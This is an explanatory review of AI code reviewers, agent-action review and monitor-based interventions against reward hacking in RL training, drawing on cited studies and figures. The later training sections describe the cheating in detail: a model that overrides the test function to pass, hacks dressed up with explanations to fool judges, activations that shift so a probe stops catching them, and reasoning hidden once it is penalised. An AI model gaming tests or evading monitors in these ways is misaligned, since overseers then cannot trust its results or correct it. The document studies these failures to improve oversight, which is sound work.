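By October 2025, OpenAI's Codex reviewer was handling more than 100,000 outside pull requests a day, according to Trębacz and colleagues. It also reviewed every pull request inside the company.

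Most earlier reviewers read little more than the diff. This is fast, but the diff often lacks the code needed to judge it. Suppose a patch deletes a check for empty file names. This is a bug unless other code, such as the calling function, checks the name. A reviewer that sees only the diff has to guess, so it may miss a bug or raise a false alarm. With access to the repository it can read the calling function, and if it can run code it can try an empty name. This probably explains why the GPT-5 reviewer with these tools missed fewer bugs and raised fewer false alarms than the one that saw only the diff. Training a model specifically for review further reduced the share of incorrect and unimportant comments.

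The team preferred precision to recall (another name for the catch rate). Developers stop using a reviewer that is slow or noisy, and then it catches nothing. OpenAI therefore accepted a slightly lower catch rate in exchange for fewer false alarms, although a reviewer used only in training can afford to be more sensitive. The team wanted comments with a high expected value, which it calculates like this:

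```
value of a comment = P(correct) × cost saved
                     − cost of checking the comment
                     − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm
```

Suppose the reviewer is 70% sure that the date parser's new argument will break other programs. Fixing the damage later would take 60 minutes, checking the comment takes 5, and a false alarm wastes another 10. The comment is worth 0.7 × 60 − 5 − 0.3 × 10 = 34 minutes, so the reviewer should post it. A comment about a spelling mistake might be 95% certain but save only one minute. Even if checking it takes one minute, its value is 0.95 × 1 − 1 − 0.05 × 10 = −0.55 minutes.

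The formula also gives the lowest probability at which a comment is worth posting:

```
P(correct) > (cost of checking + cost of a false alarm)
             / (cost saved + cost of a false alarm)
```

This is 15 ÷ 70, or about 21%, for the 60-minute fault, and about 2.5% for a fault that would take ten hours to fix. A reviewer should therefore report even unlikely suspicions if the possible damage is serious.

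The harm from a false alarm is the hardest part to estimate, because it includes lost trust. A developer who has read five wrong comments may ignore the sixth. If an agent handles the comments instead of a person, checking them takes less effort, but Cuadron and Gupta found that needless repairs sometimes break working code.

The reviewer commented on 36% of the pull requests written entirely by Codex. People changed the code after 46% of those comments, compared with 53% of comments on human-written pull requests. The lower rate could mean that the reviewer raises more false alarms on Codex's code, or that people put less effort into code they didn't write.

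OpenAI uses this comparison to check whether Codex is learning to evade its own reviewer. It concludes that the reviewer remains similarly effective, but acknowledges that the comparison is only a rough proxy. If the writer and the reviewer share a blind spot, the reviewer doesn't comment on the resulting faults, so they don't affect the 46%.

Trębacz and colleagues also varied how much computation the reviewer could use. They measured how many problems GPT-5.1-Codex could find again after an earlier reviewer had found them and people had confirmed them. It found a large share with far fewer tokens than it takes to write the code. But it found fewer of the problems in Codex's code than in human code, and its performance on Codex's code fell faster as the budget shrank. A company that spends less on review may therefore miss more problems, especially in the code its agents write. The test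 can't measure how many problems both reviewers missed.

The team also reports that fewer merged pull requests now need a later bug fix. This would be the most important result, but the post gives no figures and no comparison group. Better coding models could have had the same effect.

### Reviewing actions instead of code

OpenAI's Auto-review, released in April 2026, judges what an agent is about to do, not the code it has finished. Codex normally works in a sandbox, where it can read files, edit a chosen folder and run local commands. Anything beyond that, such as using the network, used to require the user's permission. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that people got tired of these requests. A sizable minority of OpenAI's own users had told Codex to allow every command that begins with "python".

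In an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. Auto-review reviewed the other 720 and denied 7. Codex found a safer way to continue after 4 of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other 3, so the user was interrupted 3 times instead of 720.

The snapshot doesn't show how many of the 713 approved actions a careful person would have stopped. In a separate sample of requests that users had approved, Auto-review approved 99.1%. This shows that it rarely blocks requests users would approve, but tired users' approvals aren't a good standard for safety.

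Dangerous actions are rare in real use, so the team wrote artificial cases to test Auto-review. It denied 90.3% of those in which an overeager agent went too far, for example by weakening security settings or sending data somewhere the user hadn't intended. OpenAI warns that Auto-review "should not be treated as a guarantee of security".

Auto-review also never reviews work done inside the sandbox. The date-parser agent wrote its fixed answers and changed the public function there, so Auto-review would not have reviewed either change.

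### Who reviews the code that agents write

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests by coding agents in popular GitHub projects. Of these, 61% had no recorded review, 23% had comments only from AI reviewers, and 16% had at least one human participant in the review. These figures may understate human review, because a maintainer can read a patch and merge it without leaving a comment.

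The low human share may not be a response to AI authorship. In projects with pull requests from both agents and people, a person visibly took part in 30% of those from agents and 31% of those from people. But about a quarter of the human comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an AI, such as a request to fix a formatting error, compared with 1.6% of those on people's pull requests. Some of the others were short remarks such as "thanks", so a count of human comments overstates how much people evaluated the code. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) warns that bot comments similarly inflate the apparent effort of review unless researchers count them separately.

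AI review is less common outside popular projects. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (Selvanayagam and Ghaleb, 2026) identified 2.8 million pull requests by agents and found an AI review on 8.8% of them. Products often reviewed their own work. When an AI reviewed a pull request by GitHub's Copilot, the reviewer was Copilot 95.7% of the time. For Codex the share was 54%, while other companies' products did nearly all the AI reviews of Claude Code's pull requests. The same product can use different models for writing and reviewing, so these figures don't show how often a model reviewed its own code. They do suggest that many teams use the reviewer that comes with their coding agent, even though the reviewer models in Cuadron and Gupta's study were most lenient towards their own faulty code.

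A survey by LeadDev, a publisher for engineering managers, gives a similar impression of companies. Kerner (2026), in *Nearly half of surveyed engineers and leaders …*, reports that 377 engineers and leaders in the US and Europe took part and 325 finished. Among respondents, 47% said that their organisations rely on AI agents to review code that those agents wrote. This is a share of respondents, not of code. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey and benefits if companies worry about agents approving their own work. Human review also remains common, with 82% saying that developers still manually review most or all AI-written code before merging it.

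It is less clear how well the respondents review AI-written code. Of them, 58% said they understand the intent of the changes but not every detail. And 11% said they mostly check that the code runs and passes its tests, so they would probably have approved the hard-coded date parser.

### What developers do with the comments

Anthropic and GitHub publish encouraging figures about their own reviewers. At Anthropic, the share of pull requests with substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54% after the company introduced its Code Review service. Engineers marked fewer than 1% of the findings as incorrect, but busy engineers may ignore wrong findings without marking them, so the real share of mistakes is probably higher. The increase in comments also doesn't show that the merged code is better. InfoQ (2026) repeats these figures and attributes them to Anthropic, so its report isn't a separate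 measurement. In August 2026, Anthropic still described the service as a research preview.

One of Anthropic's examples is more persuasive than its averages. An engineer changed a single line in a live service, and the reviewer warned that the change would break logins. The engineer fixed it before merging and said they wouldn't have noticed the problem themselves. The reviewer seems to have prevented a real defect, but a company naturally publishes its best cases.

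GitHub's *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting* reports that Copilot now does more than one in five code reviews on GitHub. It comments in 71% of its reviews. Giving it access to the wider repository increased positive feedback by 8.1%, which fits OpenAI's experience. Later, a stronger reasoning model increased positive feedback by another 6% but made reviews take 16% longer. The feedback includes thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions, so it depends on which developers react.

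A large number of reviews also doesn't mean that people read them. *Copilot usage metrics now identify active and passive Copilot code review users* (2026) explains that GitHub now lets companies count the developers who interact with Copilot's reviews separately from those whose pull requests Copilot reviews automatically.

*Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk*, an independent study by Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), covers 54,713 comments by three AI reviewers in 341 Python projects. Developers marked 73% of Copilot's comments as resolved, 67% of Cursor's and 55% of Codex's. Marking a comment as resolved closes the discussion, but it doesn't prove that anyone changed the code.

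An unresolved comment can also be useful. The researchers read 470 unresolved discussions in which a developer had replied. In 114, the developer had accepted the comment but left the discussion open. In 112, the developer explained that the code was deliberate, and in 67 the comment was wrong. In one of the 112, the code followed a logging design that the reviewer didn't know about. Better access to the project's decisions might prevent some of these false alarms. However, 93% of the unresolved comments had no reply, so nobody knows what developers thought of them.

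*Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) used a stricter measure, the share of suggested code that entered the project. Developers adopted 16.6% of the AI reviewers' suggestions and 56.5% of the human reviewers'. The adopted AI suggestions increased the size and complexity of the code more than the adopted human ones did. This may be harmless if the extra lines handle a real case, but it resembles a problem Anthropic has warned about, in which agents add unnecessary layers to satisfy a reviewer.

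These results look contradictory mainly because each source counts something different.

| Source | Reviewer | What the source counts | Result |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Trębacz and colleagues | Codex | Comments followed by a code change | 46% on Codex's code, 53% on human code |
| Anthropic | Code Review | Findings that engineers mark as incorrect | Under 1% |
| GitHub | Copilot | Reviews that contain comments | 71% |
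| Cynthia and colleagues | Copilot, Cursor and Codex | Comments that developers mark as resolved | 73%, 67% and 55% |
| Zhong and colleagues | Several AI reviewers | Suggested code that enters the project | 16.6% |

None of these measures counts prevented defects. A developer may accept a comment about a variable name, or fix a bug that the tests would have caught an hour later. Some accepted changes will introduce new bugs. Sun, Kuang and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?*, studied 16 review tools and found that short comments with code snippets were more likely to lead to changes, as were reviews that a developer had requested, perhaps because someone who asks for a review is ready to act on it. A vendor could therefore raise its acceptance rate by posting only easy suggestions, which might not make the software any safer.

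Merge rates are just as hard to interpret. In *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality*, Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues (2026) found that 45% of pull requests with comments only from bots were merged, compared with 68% of those with comments only from people. They suggest that noisy comments lead developers to abandon their work. But a person who comments on a pull request is usually already interested in it, which makes a merge more likely whatever the comment. The researchers also measured noise only in the 98 bot-reviewed pull requests that developers had abandoned, so comments on the merged ones may have been just as noisy.

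### Later defects and workload

A better measure is how often merged code needs a fix. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) looked for later pull requests that repaired a merged change within 30 days. It first searched for fixes that edited the same files, then used Claude Opus 4.8 to judge whether each one repaired the earlier change. About 90% of the model's positive judgments were correct.

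Agents' changes needed a fix 3.7% of the time, compared with 2.3% for human changes. Within the same projects, the odds of a fix were 1.62 times as high for agents' changes (95% interval 1.10 to 2.39). The changes date from the first half of 2025, so current agents may do better. The true defect rates are higher than these figures, since many bugs take longer than a month to appear or never get a separate fix.

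The study doesn't show whether review helps. Across all projects, the agents' changes that later needed a fix had received slightly less review than the others. Within a project, however, a change with ten times as many review comments and verdicts had 2.4 times the odds of needing a fix. Difficult changes attract more discussion and also break more often, so the amount of review partly reflects how hard the task was, and the higher odds don't show that review causes bugs.

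*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. The company had set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer. By the end, AI had written about 90% of the pull requests, and each reviewer was handling about twice as many as before. Automated reviewers soon covered more pull requests than people did, and people increasingly approved changes without comment.

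Despite this, the rates of reversed changes and later fixes stayed about the same. Automated review may have made up for less careful human review, but the AI-written code may also have needed less review, or its faults may not yet have been found. The study can't separate these explanations because it compared developers before and after they started using AI coding tools, not teams with and without an AI reviewer.

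Xu, Medappa and Tunc (2026), in *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?*, compared 689 maintainers of open-source projects who began using Copilot's reviewer with a control group of 1,902 who didn't. After adoption, maintainers reviewed about 10% more pull requests, with about 14% more comments on each. Submissions by people rose at first and later fell below the control group's level, while submissions by bots kept rising.

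Pull requests from people merged slightly faster if Copilot had reviewed them, while those from bots merged more slowly. The result for bots is weak evidence about coding agents, because most of these bots follow fixed rules, for example to update a project's dependencies. The maintainers also chose when to adopt the reviewer, and some may have done so because they expected more work. Above all, the study measures workload and speed, so even with a control group it can't show whether fewer defects reached users.

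A company could test this directly by running its reviewer on every pull request, hiding the comments on a random half, and counting the later fixes in each half. If 3.7% of changes normally need a fix and review prevents a quarter of those, the test would need roughly 12,000 pull requests for a good chance of detecting the difference. OpenAI's reviewer was handling that many about every three hours in late 2025. None of the companies or researchers above reports such a test.

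### Relying on a clean review

When an AI reviewer finds nothing, people may check the code less carefully, which can cancel the benefit of the review. Suppose a developer working alone catches half of all faults, and an AI reviewer catches 40%, independently of the developer. If the developer reads every patch as carefully as before, only 30% of the faults get through (0.5 × 0.6). If the developer approves every patch that the AI reviewer passes, 60% get through, compared with 50% without an AI reviewer. With these numbers, the AI reviewer reduces the faults that get through only if the developer still catches more than a sixth of those it missed.

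A preference for precision makes a clean review weaker evidence of a correct patch than it seems. In the earlier example, a 20% suspicion of a one-hour fault wasn't worth a comment, so the developer couldn't tell whether the reviewer had such a suspicion or was confident in the patch. A wrapper could save these weaker suspicions and use them to choose which patches without comments a person should read. It should also show the developer any comments that come with an acceptance, since Shen and colleagues' reviewers often described a defect and accepted the patch anyway.

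People are likely to rely too much on AI reviewers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI suggestions while labelling data. They corrected fewer wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort, and people who liked AI also corrected fewer. Checking a patch takes far more effort than correcting a label, so the problem could be worse in code review, although the experiment didn't test that.

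Comments can also direct attention to the wrong place. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* cites a controlled study in which expert developers reviewed code with AI reviews to help them. They found additional minor problems but no additional serious ones, and they didn't save any time.

In the LeadDev survey, 74% of respondents said that a person always or usually verifies what an AI reviewer flags. This check protects against false alarms, but not against faults that the AI reviewer misses. At CodeRabbit, most low-risk changes go out without human review, according to its chief executive, Harjot Gill. The company tracks the defects that each engineer introduces. If an engineer releases risky changes without asking for a review, people review that engineer's work until the record improves.

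That policy requires a company to know which defects reached its users, but only 22% of the survey's respondents said their organisations track this. A company without such records could start by having people review a random sample of the patches that the AI reviewer passed, without seeing its verdict. If they found 6 faulty patches in a sample of 300, at least about 2% of the patches the AI reviewer passed would be faulty.

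## Experiments that use reviewers during training

The reviewers described so far judge finished work, and their verdicts don't change the coding agent's model. A developer can also use the verdicts to train the model. In reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to each problem, a program scores them, and training makes the model more likely to write answers like those that scored above average. A reviewer can lower the scores of answers it flags as gaming.

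A reviewer's errors matter much more in training than in daily use. Suppose a reviewer recognises fixed answers inside the date parser but overlooks them in a separate data file. If one cheat in twenty uses a data file, the reviewer catches 95% of cheats in daily use. In training, those 95% are penalised and the other 5% get full marks, so the model learns to use data files. The catch rate could fall close to zero without any change to the reviewer. False alarms can also teach the model to avoid harmless code.

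### A loophole in the tests

Wong, Engels and Nanda (2025), in *Steering RL Training*, compared several ways of using a reviewer in training. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on 992 medium and hard LeetCode programming problems. The model received a large reward for passing the tests and a small one for correctly formatted code.

To grade an answer, the software called a function named `run_tests()`, a name that appeared in each problem. If the model defined its own `run_tests()` in its answer, that function replaced the real tests. The researchers didn't mention this possibility in the prompt. They counted an answer as hacking if it passed the model's own tests but failed the real ones.

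Before training, the model hacked or tried to hack in 0.09% of its answers. In every run without a reviewer, it found the loophole within about the first 100 of 200 training steps. After training, it hacked on 79% of new problems, and on another 14% it solved the problem but also replaced the tests. These problems used other names for the test function, so the model hadn't just memorised `run_tests()`. A model trained without the loophole almost never hacked, and the researchers used it as the baseline for coding performance.

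### Penalty or exclusion

The researchers tested several monitors, their term for reviewers that flag hacking during training. The ground-truth monitor had the correct label for every answer. For less accurate versions, they flipped 10% or 30% of those labels at random. They also tried a probe, a small classifier that reads the numbers a model computes internally while it processes text. The last monitor was a judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, whose prompt listed typical cheats, including overwriting the test function.

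The researchers either penalized flagged answers, subtracting as much reward as a correct answer earned, or excluded them from training. They ran each combination three times.

| Monitor | Hacking with a penalty | Hacking with exclusion | Coding performance |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Ground truth | About 0% | 0.9% | Better than the baseline |
| Probe | 0% | One of three runs learned to hack | Better than with the judge |
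| Judge | No run above 20% | Two of three runs learned to hack | Clearly worse than with ground truth or the probe |

With 10% of the labels flipped, the penalty left an average hacking rate of 15%, because one of the three runs learned to hack. The probe did better, even though it was right only 80% of the time during training. The judge caught 85% to 95% of the hacks but was right only about half the time, so it must have flagged many honest answers. This probably explains the poor coding performance.

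Exclusion preserved slightly more coding ability than a penalty at the same monitor accuracy (2.3 points, p = 0.03). A penalty applies to the whole answer, so the model may learn to avoid parts of it that were fine. Exclusion avoids this problem, but it never teaches the model that hacking is bad. It also leaves fewer answers to learn from. In one run, the probe excluded more than half of the answers, and the hacks it missed made up most of what remained.

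The researchers also tried inoculation prompting, which needs no monitor. During training, the developer adds an instruction that tells the model to pass the tests by any means, or even describes the loophole. The developer then removes the instruction, hoping the model has learned to hack only when asked. Some runs ended with little hacking, but in others the model learned the hack almost completely. The prompt that prevented hacking best also harmed coding performance most. On this evidence, a penalty from even a mediocre monitor is more dependable.

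### Ten runs instead of three

With so few runs, chance can decide a result. *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* (2026), a later version of the research, still described such methods as a viable way to control hacking. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) then ran each setup ten times for 400 steps and got much worse results. In most runs with a simple probe or judge penalty, the model learned to hack. Coding performance ended slightly above the untrained model's with the judge and slightly below it with the probe.

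The new experiment trained for longer and used more runs. Its probe was also trained on examples of other kinds of deception rather than on overwritten tests, and its judge's prompt didn't describe the loophole. This is a more realistic test, since a developer who knew about the loophole would close it. The earlier success therefore depended partly on monitors that had been trained or prompted to detect this particular loophole.

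Exclusion also failed in four of ten runs with the ground-truth monitor, which makes no mistakes. The monitor flagged an answer only if it replaced the tests and was also wrong. Correct answers that replaced the tests still earned a reward, which reinforced replacing them, and the model eventually did so with wrong answers too. A reviewer that flags only successful cheating can therefore miss the earlier behavior that leads to it.

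The judges' accuracy before training poorly predicted how well the trained model would perform. Two of the judges, Qwen3 235B and GLM 5.1, were each right about 85% of the time on a fixed set of answers. The model solved 12.7% of the test problems after training with Qwen3 235B as the judge, and 19.4% after training with the more capable GLM 5.1. Letting the judges reason before answering helped Qwen3 235B but made GLM 5.1 worse.

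### When hacking pays

The rewards help explain why some monitors fail. In these experiments, correct formatting earned 0.5, passing the tests earned 3, and a flag cost 3. Suppose a monitor catches 90% of hacks and wrongly flags 10% of honest answers, and the model can solve 35% of the problems. The average rewards are then:

```
hacking       = 0.5 + 3 − 0.90 × 3        = 0.80
honest answer = 0.5 + 0.35 × 3 − 0.10 × 3 = 1.25
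```

Honest work pays better here. In general, with c as the catch rate, o as over-rejection and s as the share of problems the model can solve, honest work pays better if:

```
c − o > 1 − s
```

The left side is Youden's J, so the monitor's J must exceed the share of problems that the model fails. The example monitor's J of 0.8 is enough only if the model solves more than 20% of the problems. On harder problems, hacking still gets the model more reward, even though the monitor is right 90% of the time.

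This fits another result from Wong and colleagues, in which all runs without a monitor learned to hack on the standard problems, but only 60% did on an easier set. But the formula is only a rough guide, because the model also has to discover the hack. In *Steering RL Training*, no run with a penalty and 30% of the labels flipped had a hacking rate above 20%, although by the formula hacking would have earned more reward unless the model solved more than 60% of the problems.

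A developer can also raise the penalty. Doubling it halves the J that the monitor needs, but also gives the monitor's output more weight in the reward. When the researchers doubled a penalty that rose with the probe's score, 40% of the runs ended up producing useless answers that the probe didn't flag.

### The monitor as part of the reward

A more fundamental objection to using a monitor in training is that once the monitor affects the reward, the model learns to satisfy the tests and the monitor together, and this combination can have loopholes too. Improving the monitor makes loopholes harder to find but doesn't guarantee that none are left. The model also gets feedback on every answer it tries, while the monitor has only a limited set of examples of what people consider cheating. On this view, as models become more capable and train for longer, they will eventually find a way past any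 learned monitor.

In the experiments, monitors with random errors did as well as or better than real probes and judges of similar or higher accuracy. Random errors have no pattern for the model to learn, so this suggests that the real monitors failed partly because their errors had a pattern it could learn. Training with the judge's penalty also led the model to add more explanations and other signs of legitimacy to its hacks, which made the judge more likely to accept them.

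With the probe, the model's activations shifted so that hacks received lower scores. This may not be evasion, because a model rewarded for many hacks might stop representing them as deceptive, and a probe for deception would then miss them. But that can't explain one run in which the model never hacked. A very sensitive probe flagged about 60% of its honest answers at first, and the activations shifted until it flagged almost none. The run looked like a complete success, but it had damaged the monitor. When the researchers tested the probe on hacks from other runs, its catch rate had fallen from 89% to 48%.

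Some failures don't fit the objection. The ground-truth monitor had no errors to exploit, and small penalties failed because hacking still increased the model's reward after the penalty. In a separate biography-writing task, the model could get more reward by inventing facts. A simple judge penalty had no effect, but a stronger judge with a lower threshold, along with easier examples, stopped the hacking. Doubling the training time on the easier programming problems didn't increase hacking either. These results show that monitors can work within a limited amount of training, but they are weak evidence about a much more capable model that trains for much longer. Wong and colleagues also found no method that fully prevented hacking without any loss of performance.

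### Why the deployed reviewer should be different

Trębacz and colleagues argue that OpenAI shouldn't use the same reviewer in training and deployment. In training, the reviewer should catch as many mistakes as possible, even if it raises more false alarms. It can also have extra information about the task, so it doesn't need to infer what the developer wanted. A deployed reviewer often has to work from an incomplete request, and it needs to raise fewer false alarms. If one reviewer served both purposes, the coding model might also learn to write overly cautious or stylised code to pass review.

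The probe's results give some support for using a sensitive monitor in training. At one threshold, it caught 51% of the hacks in a test set and flagged 10% of the other answers. At a lower threshold, it caught 88% and flagged 40%. The lower threshold was less accurate overall (70% against 76%) but had a higher J, the catch rate minus the false alarm rate (0.48 against 0.41). A deployed reviewer that rejected 40% of good patches would be almost useless. But false alarms do harm in training too, as the poor coding performance with the Haiku judge shows. The run that damaged its probe also used a very sensitive setting.

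Keeping the deployed reviewer out of training doesn't fully protect it from being fooled. In three of the runs with Qwen3 235B as the training judge, that judge's accuracy fell by 43%. The accuracy of three other judges on the same answers fell by 30% to 34%, although the model had never trained against them. Different prompts or stronger judges might be harder to fool, but a company can't assume that a reviewer from another provider will make different mistakes.

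### Larger models

All of these training runs used a four-billion-parameter model that answered without reasoning first, so they may be a poor guide to frontier coding agents. A larger model might find subtler ways to evade a monitor, or it might hack less because it can solve more problems honestly. *Steering RL Training* reports that Anthropic found that penalties based on correct labels helped stop reward hacking from leading to broader misbehaviour in a large model. This is encouraging, but developers don't normally have correct labels for hacks they haven't discovered. Trębacz and colleagues describe automated checks in Codex's training but don't report how often the model gamed them.

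Reasoning models also give monitors more to read, but Wong and colleagues cite evidence that penalising visible reasoning can teach a model to hide it.

A company that trains its own coding model should therefore retest its deployed reviewer after each round of training. The retest needs fresh examples of gaming from the new model, labelled with tests that the model couldn't influence. The reviewer could do as well as ever on old examples, because they don't include any new ways of gaming the model has since learned.
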